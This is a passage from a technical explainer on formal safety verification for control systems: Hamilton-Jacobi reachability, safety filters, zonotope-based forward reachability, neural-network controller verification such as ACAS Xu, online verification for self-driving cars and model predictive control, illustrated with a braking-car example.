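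Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, considered four possible rules. If both players had to fix their entire plans in advance, the controller could not react to anything, unlike the controllers engineers use. If the opponent could see all the controller's future inputs, its actions could depend on information that could not affect any real disturbance. Letting both players react to the current state is more realistic but hard to turn into a differential equation.

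They therefore chose *non-anticipative strategies*, in which the opponent sees the controller's past and present inputs, but not future ones. This gives the opponent at least as much information as it would have if both players saw only the state. The rule may therefore make the computed unsafe set too large, but not too small.

The opponent can react to the controller's choices, although real wind does not react to steering. Bansal and colleagues explain that this advantage represents the fact that, whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for it.

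With this rule, the largest robust safe set has an exact definition. Viability theorists call it the *discriminating kernel* of the constraint set *K*:

Disc(*K*) = { *x*₀ ∈ *K* : for every non-anticipative strategy of the opponent, some input signal *u*(·) keeps *x*(*t*) in *K* for all *t* ≥ 0 }.

Without a disturbance, it is the viability kernel.

For many systems the order of moves makes no difference. Mitchell (2004) notes in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* that this holds whenever the input and the disturbance contribute separate additive terms. The braking car is an example, since its acceleration is *u* + *d*.

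### Working backwards one step at a time

Suppose the system moves in steps, numbered *k*, up to a horizon *H*. At step *H* no moves remain, so the value is the current margin, *V*_H(*x*) = *g*(*x*).

One step earlier, the controller picks *u*, the opponent sees it and picks *d*, and the system moves to *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*). The value there is already known. The opponent picks the *d* that makes it smallest, so the controller picks the *u* for which this smallest value is largest. But the worst moment of the run may also be now, before anyone moves. The value is therefore the smaller of the present margin and the best the controller can secure from the next step on:

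*V*ₖ(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }.

Engineers call this the Isaacs equation. Without the *g*(*x*) term, *V* would measure only the margin at the end of the run, so a car that had passed through the wall would count as safe.

The whole-number car from the viability calculation shows how the recursion works without a disturbance. At distance 7 and speed 4, the value with no steps left is 7. With one step left, the best the car can do is brake to speed 3 and move to distance 4, so the value is 4. With two steps left it is 2, and with three or more it is 1, which means the car can stop with one unit to spare. At distance 5 and speed 4, the same calculation gives 5, 2, 0 and then −1. The value turns negative at three steps, the same step at which the deletion algorithm removes that state.

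The value function therefore gives everything the deletion algorithm finds, plus the size of the margin. A longer horizon can lower the value but never raise it, because the opponent has more time. According to Hsu and colleagues, the value typically stops changing after finitely many steps. The states where the final *V* is at least zero form the largest robust safe set, and the maximizing input at each state is the best fallback.

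### The same recursion in continuous time

A real car moves continuously, so the step has to shrink to zero. Over a short time Δ*t*, the value at the next state is roughly *V* plus Δ*t* times its rate of change along the motion. Put this into the recursion, subtract *V* from both sides, and let Δ*t* shrink. The result is a *variational inequality*, which Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, writes as

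min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + *H*(*x*, ∇*V*), *g*(*x*) − *V*(*x*, *t*) } = 0, with *V*(*x*, *T*) = *g*(*x*) at the final time *T*.

The gradient ∇*V* lists the slope of *V* in each state variable. The Hamiltonian *H* is the rate at which *V* changes as the state moves, when the control *u* is chosen to maximize that rate and the disturbance *d* to minimize it: *H* = max over *u* of min over *d* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*).

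Neither expression inside the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If *g* − *V* is zero, the present margin is the worst of the run. Otherwise the worst margin comes later, and *V* stays constant along the path that optimal play produces.

Mitchell and colleagues derive an equivalent equation by letting the opponent freeze the system at any moment. The controller then gains nothing by steering the system through the failure set and out again, because the opponent can freeze it inside.

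*V* often has kinks, where the slope used in the equation does not exist. For example, a car heading straight for a pillar may do equally well by swerving left or right, but if it starts slightly to one side, swerving to that side is better. The slope of *V* therefore jumps between the two sides. If we ignore the kinks, the equation no longer has a unique solution.

A simpler equation shows why. Suppose a function *V* on a corridor from −1 to 1 must be zero at both ends and satisfy |*V*′| = 1, so that its slope is always 1 or −1. The distance to the nearer end, 1 − |*x*|, satisfies this except at its kink in the middle, but so does any zigzag of slopes 1 and −1 that starts and ends at zero, except at its own kinks. A *viscosity solution* must also pass a test at each kink, which compares it with smooth curves that touch it there. For this equation, peaks pass the test and valleys fail, so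 1 − |*x*| is the only viscosity solution. The safety game's equation also has a unique viscosity solution, which is the true value of the game.

### The car's value, with and without a disturbance

For the car moving towards the wall, the controller's best choice is full braking and the opponent's best is to add 0.2 to the acceleration. The car then slows at 0.8 metres per second squared and needs *v*²/1.6 metres to stop. For *v* > 0, its value is

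- *V* = *s* − *v*²/2 without the disturbance
- *V* = *s* − *v*²/1.6 with it.

If the car is standing still or moving away, *V* = *s* in both cases.

The second formula satisfies the equation. *V* does not depend on time, its slope in *s* is 1, and its slope in *v* is −1.25*v*. Distance changes at rate −*v* and speed at rate *u* + *d*, so *H* = −*v* + max over *u* of min over *d* of −1.25*v*(*u* + *d*). The maximum is at *u* = −1 and the minimum at *d* = 0.2, which gives *H* = −*v* + 1.25*v* × 0.8 = 0, as required.

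At 8 metres and 3.8 m/s, the value is 0.78 without the disturbance, so the car can stop 78 centimetres from the wall. Under the worst disturbance, the value is about −1.03, so the car would need about another 1.03 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The disturbance lowers the highest safe speed at 8 metres from 4 m/s to about 3.6 m/s.

Mitchell and colleagues' theorem is that the states with *V* ≤ 0 are exactly those from which the opponent can force the system into a closed failure set. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that the theorem needs another condition when *V* is exactly zero. At each state and for each input, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set.

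In their counterexample, a point moves steadily towards a single-point obstacle. Its sideways velocity is *a* + *b*, where the controller picks *a* anywhere from −1 to 1 and the opponent picks *b* as either −1 or 1. When the point is lined up with the obstacle, *V* is zero and the theorem implies that the state is doomed. But the controller can always avoid the obstacle, because the opponent can't choose a value in between to cancel the controller's input exactly. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry about this immediately. The car meets the condition anyway, because its disturbance can take any value from −0.2 to 0.2 and is added to the acceleration.

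### Two aircraft on a collision course

Few games have a formula for *V*, so engineers compute it on a grid of states. Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a pursuit game between two vehicles that fly at fixed speed and can change only how fast they turn. The controller steers the evader, and the opponent steers the pursuer and tries to cause a collision.

Each vehicle has a position in the plane and a heading, which makes six variables. Only the relative motion matters, so three are enough: how far the pursuer is ahead of the evader, how far it is to the side, and the difference between their headings. In the test, both vehicles travelled at 5 metres per second and could turn at up to 1 radian per second, and coming within 5 metres counted as a collision. The grid had about 1.6 million points.

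The unsafe set stopped growing after about 2.6 seconds of simulated time. It reaches well ahead of the evader but hardly behind it, because both vehicles always move forward.

Mitchell and colleagues chose this game because, for identical vehicles, game theory gives the exact boundary. They compared the computed set with about 240,000 points on that boundary. The average error was less than 3 per cent of a grid cell's width, and the largest was roughly one cell, or about 0.24 metres. They attribute this accuracy to *V* being continuous, which lets the program place the boundary between grid points. The viability algorithm only marks each grid point as kept or deleted.

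However, the computed safe set can be too large or too small. The program is designed to approximate the boundary as accurately as possible, not to keep the computed set inside the true one, so it can classify an unsafe state as safe. Some viability algorithms guarantee the direction of their error, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that Hamilton-Jacobi methods did not yet do so. An engineer who relies on the computed set should therefore accept only states whose value exceeds the possible error.

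They also applied the game to real air traffic, using recorded radar positions from the centre in Oakland that controls northern California and Nevada. Controllers there must keep aircraft more than five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft, they solved two games, with each aircraft in turn as the pursuer. In one case, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the unsafe set of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco, and the controller had resolved the conflict by telling the San Francisco flight to descend. Across about 1,600 cases, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

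### Overriding only unsafe commands

Once *V* is known, it can supervise any task controller, including a learned one. At each step, the filter takes the command *u* that the task controller proposes and works out the worst value that could follow:

- If min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) ≥ 0, it passes the command unchanged.
- Otherwise, it applies the fallback input, the one that makes the worst next value as large as possible.

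Engineers call this the *least restrictive* filter because it overrides only commands that could take the system out of the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues point out that a task controller behind the filter can still perform as well as any controller that meets the safety requirement, since the filter never blocks a safe command.

Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and the filter checks its commands every 0.1 seconds. The table gives the worst value after one step.

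| Speed (m/s) | Proposed command | Worst value after 0.1 s (m) | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | full throttle | 1.6 | passes it |
| 3.5 | full throttle | −0.5 | brakes fully |
| 3.5 | coast | −0.1 | brakes fully |
| 3.5 | half braking | 0.1 | passes it |

At 3 m/s the task controller may accelerate towards the wall. At 3.5 m/s it has to brake, but it doesn't have to brake fully.

Some filters check only the present state and intervene when *V* reaches zero. This works if the filter can react instantly, but Borquez shows that it can fail when commands change only at fixed intervals. At 8 metres and 3.5 m/s, the car's value is still 0.34, so such a filter would allow full throttle. By the next check, the value could be −0.5, and braking could no longer be guaranteed to save the car. Borquez therefore adds to the unsafe set every state that could reach it within one interval under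 the worst possible command and disturbance, and the filter intervenes at the boundary of this larger set.

The filter can also make a machine's motion jerky. Near the boundary of the safe set, the filter brakes fully, and because the real disturbance is usually milder than the worst one, the value soon rises again. The task controller then regains control, speeds up, and triggers the filter again. Hsu and colleagues warn that this chatter can occur with any task controller that repeatedly commands actions that would take the system out of the safe set.

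On a walking robot, the effect may be worse than discomfort. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot with 36 state variables under adversarial disturbances. The robot stayed safe in 16 per cent of 50 trials with no filter, 38 per cent with a switching filter, and 100 per cent with a filter that made smaller changes to the commands. Both filters used a neural network's approximation of the value function, so the exact guarantee did not apply to either.

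### What a hundred points per axis costs

Like the viability algorithm, this method needs a grid that soon becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points per axis and 4 bytes to store each value, the totals are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the car) | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 (two aircraft) | 1 million | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
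| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 10 (a simple drone model) | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |

Each extra variable multiplies the amount of computation by 100. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions multiplies the running time by at least eight. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables and found four or five slow but feasible. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables.

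The most effective way to avoid this is to split the system into parts. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that gives exact results for some systems whose parts share variables, inputs or disturbances. Their examples include a six-variable drone avoiding an obstacle and a ten-variable drone reaching a target. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) splits a ten-variable model into two blocks of four variables, one for each horizontal direction, and a block of two for height. At 100 points per axis, the three grids need about 200 million points in total, compared with 10²⁰ for a single grid.

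When a system can't be split exactly, engineers can treat a variable that links two parts as a disturbance. Each part must then cope with any value of that variable, so the resulting set is smaller but still safe. This avoids the error in the viability section's two-variable example, where separate analyses accepted unsafe states. Some systems with fast and slow parts can also be reduced to a smaller game. *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (Hirsch and Herbert, 2025) identifies one class of these and applies the result to two biological models.

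Splitting the system helps less when the constraint depends on several parts together. Whether a drone hits a spherical obstacle, for example, depends on all three of its position coordinates. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests a ten-variable drone flying among spheres and reports that the true value function still cannot be computed on a grid. It uses a learned approximation instead, as most work in high dimensions now does.

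Faster hardware now lets engineers solve problems with three or four variables in a fraction of a second. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that computes the two-aircraft set in 9 milliseconds, or 112 times a second, with 51 points per axis. On the same hardware and at the same precision, it ran 6 to 17 times faster than a widely used open-source solver. A four-variable game took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51 points.

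Earlier projects typically spent minutes or hours computing the set in advance, and the machine then looked up values from it. That set is out of date as soon as the wind, the obstacles or the machine differ from what the engineers assumed. A robot that can compute the set 112 times a second can update it whenever these conditions change. But Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables and that "we only move the constants". At 100 points per axis, a solver a thousand times faster can handle only one and a half more variables in the same time.

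### Is the worst case too cautious?

Wind does not act against aircraft on purpose, and most drivers try not to collide, so critics can fairly object that a controller prepared for a perfectly hostile opponent will give up speed and space to guard against dangers that almost never arise.

The usual reply is that the engineer limits what the opponent can do by choosing the disturbance bound. At 8 metres from the wall, the car's highest safe speed is 4 m/s with no disturbance, about 3.8 with a bound of 0.1, 3.6 with 0.2 and 2.8 with 0.5. With a bound of 1, the opponent can cancel the brakes, and no speed towards the wall is safe. The air-traffic test suggests that assuming a hostile opponent need not cause many false alarms if the opponent has realistic limits. The pursuers in that test tried to collide, but they could only fly and turn as real airliners do.

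The bound can also change during operation. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one neural value function for a car, with the road's grip and the size of the disturbance as inputs. Engineers can therefore make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it. A smaller bound always gives a larger safe set, but the guarantee lapses if the real disturbance exceeds the bound, so engineers have to base the bound on evidence about the machine and its surroundings.

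This reply addresses the size of a disturbance but not how it changes over time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their method lets an unknown quantity jump between values at any moment, which may be far too pessimistic for something constant or slow to change. This doesn't make the car's result more pessimistic, because its worst disturbance is a constant 0.2. But for a drone in a corridor with a steady crosswind of unknown direction, the method allows the wind to blow left when the drone is near the left wall and right when it is near the right wall, which a steady wind can't do. If the drone can measure the wind, engineers can avoid this problem by computing a value function for each wind speed.

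A bound also does not reflect how likely each disturbance is. A gust that comes once a century counts as much as one that comes every minute if both are within the bound. The alternative is a probabilistic guarantee, which allows a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump does little harm. They are more wary of it for cars, because many of the most dangerous events on the road are so rare that a system could fail every time one occurred and still look safe on average.

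## Forward reachable sets: enclosing every possible future of a given controller

The safety value function gives the margin the best possible controller could keep, but the controller installed in the car may do worse. A car 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s has a value of about 2.4 metres, yet a faulty controller that holds the throttle open will drive it into the wall.

Forward reachability tests whether a given controller keeps the system safe, not whether some controller could. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable set at time *t* as every state the machine and its controller can be in at *t* after starting in a specified initial set. If there is a disturbance, the set must also include the states reachable under every disturbance within the bound. If no state reachable up to the horizon is in the failure set, the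 controller is safe until then.

Suppose the car's controller starts to brake fully 8 metres from the wall. The speed sensor gives a range of 2.9 to 3.1 m/s, and the disturbance varies the effective braking from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s². The shortest stopping distance is 2.9²/2.4, or 3.5 metres, and the longest is 3.1²/1.6, or 6.0 metres. The car therefore always stops between 2.0 and 4.5 metres from the wall. Stopping takes less than four seconds, but the result holds forever if the car keeps its brakes on after stopping.

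### Pushing a set through the dynamics

Two formulas were enough here because the worst combination was obvious. For most systems it isn't, and *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that the reachability problem is undecidable for general dynamical systems, so no algorithm can solve every case. Engineers therefore compute an *outer approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some others.

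The computer needs a simple shape to represent the set, such as a box (a range for each variable), an ellipsoid or a *zonotope*. A zonotope stores a centre *c* and a list of vectors *g*₁, …, *g*ₚ called generators, and contains every point

*c* + *β*₁*g*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*g*ₚ, with each *β* between −1 and 1.

In the plane, one generator gives a line segment, two usually give a parallelogram, and more give a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A box is a zonotope whose generators lie along the axes.

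For a linear system, each time step works as follows:

1. Multiply the centre and every generator by the matrix that describes the dynamics, and add the known input to the centre.
2. Add the disturbance set by appending its generators to the list.
3. Enlarge the result to cover the motion between this step and the last.
4. If the list has become too long, replace it with a shorter one that describes a larger set.

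For a nonlinear system, the program uses a linear approximation and adds a set big enough to contain the approximation error. Zonotopes suit this work. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) points out that they make linear transformation and addition efficient, and the exact result of either operation is another zonotope. Other common shapes don't have this property, since an axis-aligned box is usually no longer axis-aligned after a rotation, and the sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid.

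The table follows the braking car for two seconds, with the disturbance constant within each second.

| Time (s) | Centre (*s*, *v*) | Generators | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 3) | (0, 0.1) | 8 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| 1 | (5.5, 2) | (−0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, 0.2) | 5.3 to 5.7 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (−0.2, 0.1), (−0.3, 0.2), (−0.1, 0.2) | 3.4 to 4.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The generator (0, 0.1) represents the uncertainty in the starting speed. A car that starts 0.1 m/s faster is 0.1 metres closer to the wall after a second and still 0.1 m/s faster, so the generator becomes (−0.1, 0.1). A disturbance of 0.2 m/s² during that second adds 0.2 m/s and brings the car 0.1 metres closer, which gives a separate generator, (−0.1, 0.2).

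A list of vectors takes far less memory than a grid of points. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), the computation for many methods of this kind grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

The list of generators can still grow too long. The car's list gains only one generator per step, but *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) considers a model estimated from data, so the dynamics are also uncertain. Multiplying a set of models with 20 generators by a zonotope with 20 generators gives 440, and the next step would give more than 9,000. The method therefore shortens the list after every step.

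### The wrapping effect

Each enlargement adds states that the system cannot reach, and the next step carries them forward along with the reachable ones. Engineers call the resulting growth the *wrapping effect*.

Enclosing the reachable set in an upright box at every step can greatly overestimate it. For a weight on a frictionless spring, position and velocity trace a circle in suitable units, so a set of states rotates without changing size. Suppose the set starts as an upright square and rotates by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If each step starts from the previous box, then after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the real states are back where they started. A zonotope avoids this growth because its generators rotate with the states.

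Zonotopes still grow when the program shortens their lists or adds linearisation errors. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to split the set into smaller ones and propagate each separately. This gives tighter enclosures but requires more runs.

An outer approximation is sound here because it includes every state the system can reach. Any extra states can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a collision. For a safe set, the sound choice is an inner approximation. If the outer approximation overlaps the failure set, that does not prove the controller unsafe, because the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches. The tool has to find an actual trajectory that fails or leave the case undecided.

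### Enclosing a neural network

A neural network controller's command depends on the state, so the program must bound the commands the network could give over the whole current set of states. The network alternates between weighted sums, which are linear, and simple nonlinear functions. The most common of these, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

If a ReLU's input *z* is always positive or always negative over the set, its output is linear. If *z* ranges from −1 to 3, the program encloses the output between zero and the line 0.75(*z* + 1). The program combines these bounds through all the layers to get two linear functions of the state, one below and one above the network's command everywhere in the set.

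Linear bounds are useful because they preserve the relation between state and command. Suppose a network brakes harder at higher speeds, with *u* = −*v*/4, and holds each command for a second. For speeds from 2 to 4 m/s, the commands range from −1 to −0.5. If the program treats speed and command as independent, it computes a next speed anywhere from 1 to 3.5 m/s. If it keeps the relation, the next speed is 0.75*v*, which is between 1.5 and 3 m/s.

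The approximation can still become too loose over many steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that, of the two main families of tools, those that propagate sets lose too much precision and those that encode the machine and network as one optimisation problem can't handle large networks. Their own method puts linear bounds on the controller and the dynamics over all time steps together, then splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. They report significant improvements but still call scalability "the central obstacle".

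### Collisions in an aircraft-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that issues turn commands to unmanned aircraft. Its early design used a large table of rules, which researchers proposed to compress by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Most studies of these networks check individual outputs, such as whether a network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that passing such checks does not prove that the two aircraft will miss each other. Whether they do also depends on how the unmanned aircraft responds and what the networks command next.

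They analysed the whole loop, using eight variables for the positions and velocities of two aircraft. They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. This answers the same question as a forward analysis because the controller is fixed. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the networks. The program then traced each set of near-collisions back one second at a time and kept only states from which the networks would issue the required command.

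Bak and Tran favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft responded to every command immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The program still found a near-collision in the rounded system, usually within a minute, and the original networks failed from the same starting states. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

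Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed. They proved the rounded system safe between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second; the proof took about 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, the original networks produced another near-collision. The near-collisions are stronger evidence than the proof, since worse sensors or slower responses would not remove the flaws. The proof covers only the rounded system under the favourable assumptions, and checks for collisions only once a second.

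Simulation missed most of the extreme cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters and found about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million. The controlled aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these near-collisions, whereas the backward analysis found a near-collision at 882.

Forward analysis has had more success with simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X designs. One forward analysis of the simplified horizontal system took 227 processor-hours for a single pair of speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran needed roughly two processor-hours (about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors) to prove their rounded version of the larger networks safe.

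### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers. The table shows a selection. "Unsafe" means the tool found a trajectory that breaks the specification, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
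|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | – | undecided |
| Keep an aeroplane within limits | 12 | unsafe, 7 s | unsafe, 6 s | – | unsafe, 2 s |
| Steer round an obstacle, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | undecided |
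| Steer round an obstacle, robust training | 4 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 8 s |
| Dock a spacecraft | 4 | undecided | – | – | undecided |

The immrax results are not directly comparable, because that tool assumed that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

The number of variables is a poor predictor of how hard a task is to verify. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor task in 33 seconds but could neither prove nor disprove the four-variable docking task. In that task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew explosively over the 40-second run. JuliaReach proved the same controller safe only after halving the range of starting velocities. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach had to shrink the starting ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

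The way engineers train the controller also affects how long the proof takes. When they trained the network for the robust version of the obstacle task on sets of states instead of single points, CORA's proof took 2 seconds instead of nearly 7 minutes.

Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, though JuliaReach got faster, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14. Large networks are therefore still hard to verify before deployment. This is one reason to check each plan they produce while the machine is running.

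### Checking every plan on the road

A self-driving car meets too many different situations to verify them all in advance, so Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, propose verifying each planned trajectory during the drive. The basic test comes from an earlier paper, Althoff and Dolan's *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). It encloses the area that each vehicle may occupy and accepts a plan if the automated car's area never overlaps any other vehicle's. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated it in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

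Used alone, this test can reject too many plans, because the enclosures grow quickly. The possible positions of a fast car that can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared span 5 metres after one second and 45 metres after three. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, require only that the car can still escape:

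1. Any planner, including a learned one, proposes an intended trajectory.
2. The verifier encloses every legal motion of the other road users.
3. It finds the latest point on the intended trajectory at which it can still guarantee an escape.
4. From there, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids all the enclosures and ends in a safe set, for example at a standstill in a suitable place.
5. The car follows the new plan only if all this succeeds. Otherwise, it continues with the last verified plan, which already contains a fail-safe manoeuvre.

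The verifier needs both an outer approximation of the other road users' motions and an inner approximation of the safe set where the manoeuvre ends.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the car just in front of it. In another, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved round a foam pedestrian at about 12 m/s. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three cases, and the car stayed safe in all 127 experiments.

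For the dense-traffic test, a human drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times, and the verifier checked the recordings afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations and would have intervened in the other 101. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified, including 26 where the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Of the 54 unjustified ones, 33 arose because the verifier did not account for right-of-way rules and so predicted that other cars would turn across the vehicle's path. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds.

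These results suggest that the method need not make a car too cautious for city driving. However, the verifier never controlled the car in that traffic. It did so only in experiments with dummies and simulated road users. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect everyone in view and that other road users behave legally, within bounds such as a top speed of 2 m/s for pedestrians. Pek and Althoff therefore promise only that the car won't *cause* a collision.

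Crowded roads also take longer to analyse. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, computes a coarse, conservative result first and refines it if time remains, so the car has a result when it needs one. *SanDRA* (2025) applies online verification to a large language model that makes driving decisions. The verifier checks the proposed actions in order until it can prove one safe, while a separate computation keeps a fail-safe plan ready.

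### Computing the enclosures before the drive

Shreyas Kousik, Sean Vaskov, Ram Vasudevan and others developed *reachability-based trajectory design*, which moves much of the computation offline. Engineers choose a family of manoeuvres described by a few numbers and compute in advance every position the robot could reach during each one, allowing for errors in following the plan. At runtime, the robot picks a manoeuvre whose set of reachable positions contains no obstacles. Each manoeuvre ends with a stop, so if the robot can't find a new one in time, it finishes the current one.

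For the car, each manoeuvre could be "hold your speed for *T* seconds, then brake fully". If the speed stays between 2.9 and 3.1 m/s before braking, the car covers at most 3.1*T* metres in that time and at most 6.0 metres while braking. At 8 metres from the wall, it can choose any *T* up to about 0.64 seconds. The runtime check only compares two distances, but the car can choose only from the manoeuvres in the family. It can't use a gentle stop followed by a slow crawl forward, even if that would also be safe, unless the engineers included it.

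## Model predictive control: proving safety with a finite plan

Computing manoeuvres in advance limits the car to the ones engineers thought of. *Model predictive control* builds a new plan at every step from any inputs the machine can produce. Each plan covers only a finite time, so whether it proves the machine can stay safe afterwards depends on the machine's state when the plan ends.

### Plan, act, plan again

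At each step, the controller:

1. measures the current state
2. searches for a sequence of inputs that keeps the predicted states within every limit up to the horizon and scores best on some objective, such as speed or fuel use
3. applies only the first input
4. starts again from the new state.

Engineers also call this *receding-horizon control*, because each new plan ends one step later than the last. Replanning corrects for errors in the previous prediction.

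Suppose the car sets a new acceleration *u* once a second. Its next speed is *v* + *u*, and its next distance is *s* − *v* − *u*/2. The controller plans two seconds ahead and maximizes the car's speed at the end of the plan.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Does a two-second plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 4 | 8 | yes |
| 1 | 16.5 | 5 | 12.5 | yes |
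| 2 | 11 | 6 | 18 | yes |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 12.5 | no |

The car starts in a safe state, but the controller accelerates it into a state where it can no longer avoid breaking a limit, even though every plan along the way stays within the limits. At 2 seconds, the plan is to brake and then accelerate, which would leave the car just touching the wall at 6 m/s. A second later, the controller finds no input that can keep the car within the limits.

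*Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) tested controllers that choose among randomly sampled plans on a simulated one-fifth-scale racing car. At a target speed of 15 m/s, two controllers that relied on the finite plan often left the track. A version that also used a learned estimate of safety beyond the horizon kept the car on the track.

### Ending the plan in a known safe set

The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a known safe set in which some controller can keep the system. For the car, this can be every state in which it is standing still and has not gone through the wall, because *u* = 0 keeps it there.

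If a valid plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. To prove it, suppose the controller has found inputs *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ that take the system through states *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, all within the limits, with *x*ₙ in the terminal set.

1. The controller applies *u*₀. If the model is exact and there is no disturbance, the system moves to *x*₁.
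2. From *x*₁, the remaining inputs *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ still lead through the same states to *x*ₙ. This plan is valid but one step too short.
3. Because *x*ₙ is in the terminal set, some permitted input keeps the system in that set for another step. Add this input to the end.
4. The new plan has *n* inputs, breaks no limit and ends in the terminal set, so a valid plan exists from *x*₁.
5. The same argument applies at *x*₁ and at every state after it.

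Every state the system visits is therefore the start of a valid plan, so the system never breaks a limit. For example, a car 8 metres from the wall and approaching it at 3 m/s can brake fully for three seconds and stop 3.5 metres from the wall. After one second it is 5.5 metres away and moving at 2 m/s, so it can brake for two more seconds and then stand still for one. The controller doesn't have to follow this shifted plan and will often find a better one, but the proof only requires that the plan exists.

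Without a terminal set, the controller accepts every state in the finite-horizon kernel, including some doomed ones. Requiring the plan to reach the terminal set in time makes the controller reject every doomed state, but it may also reject safe states from which the system cannot reach the set in time.

### Rejecting a car with 100 metres to spare

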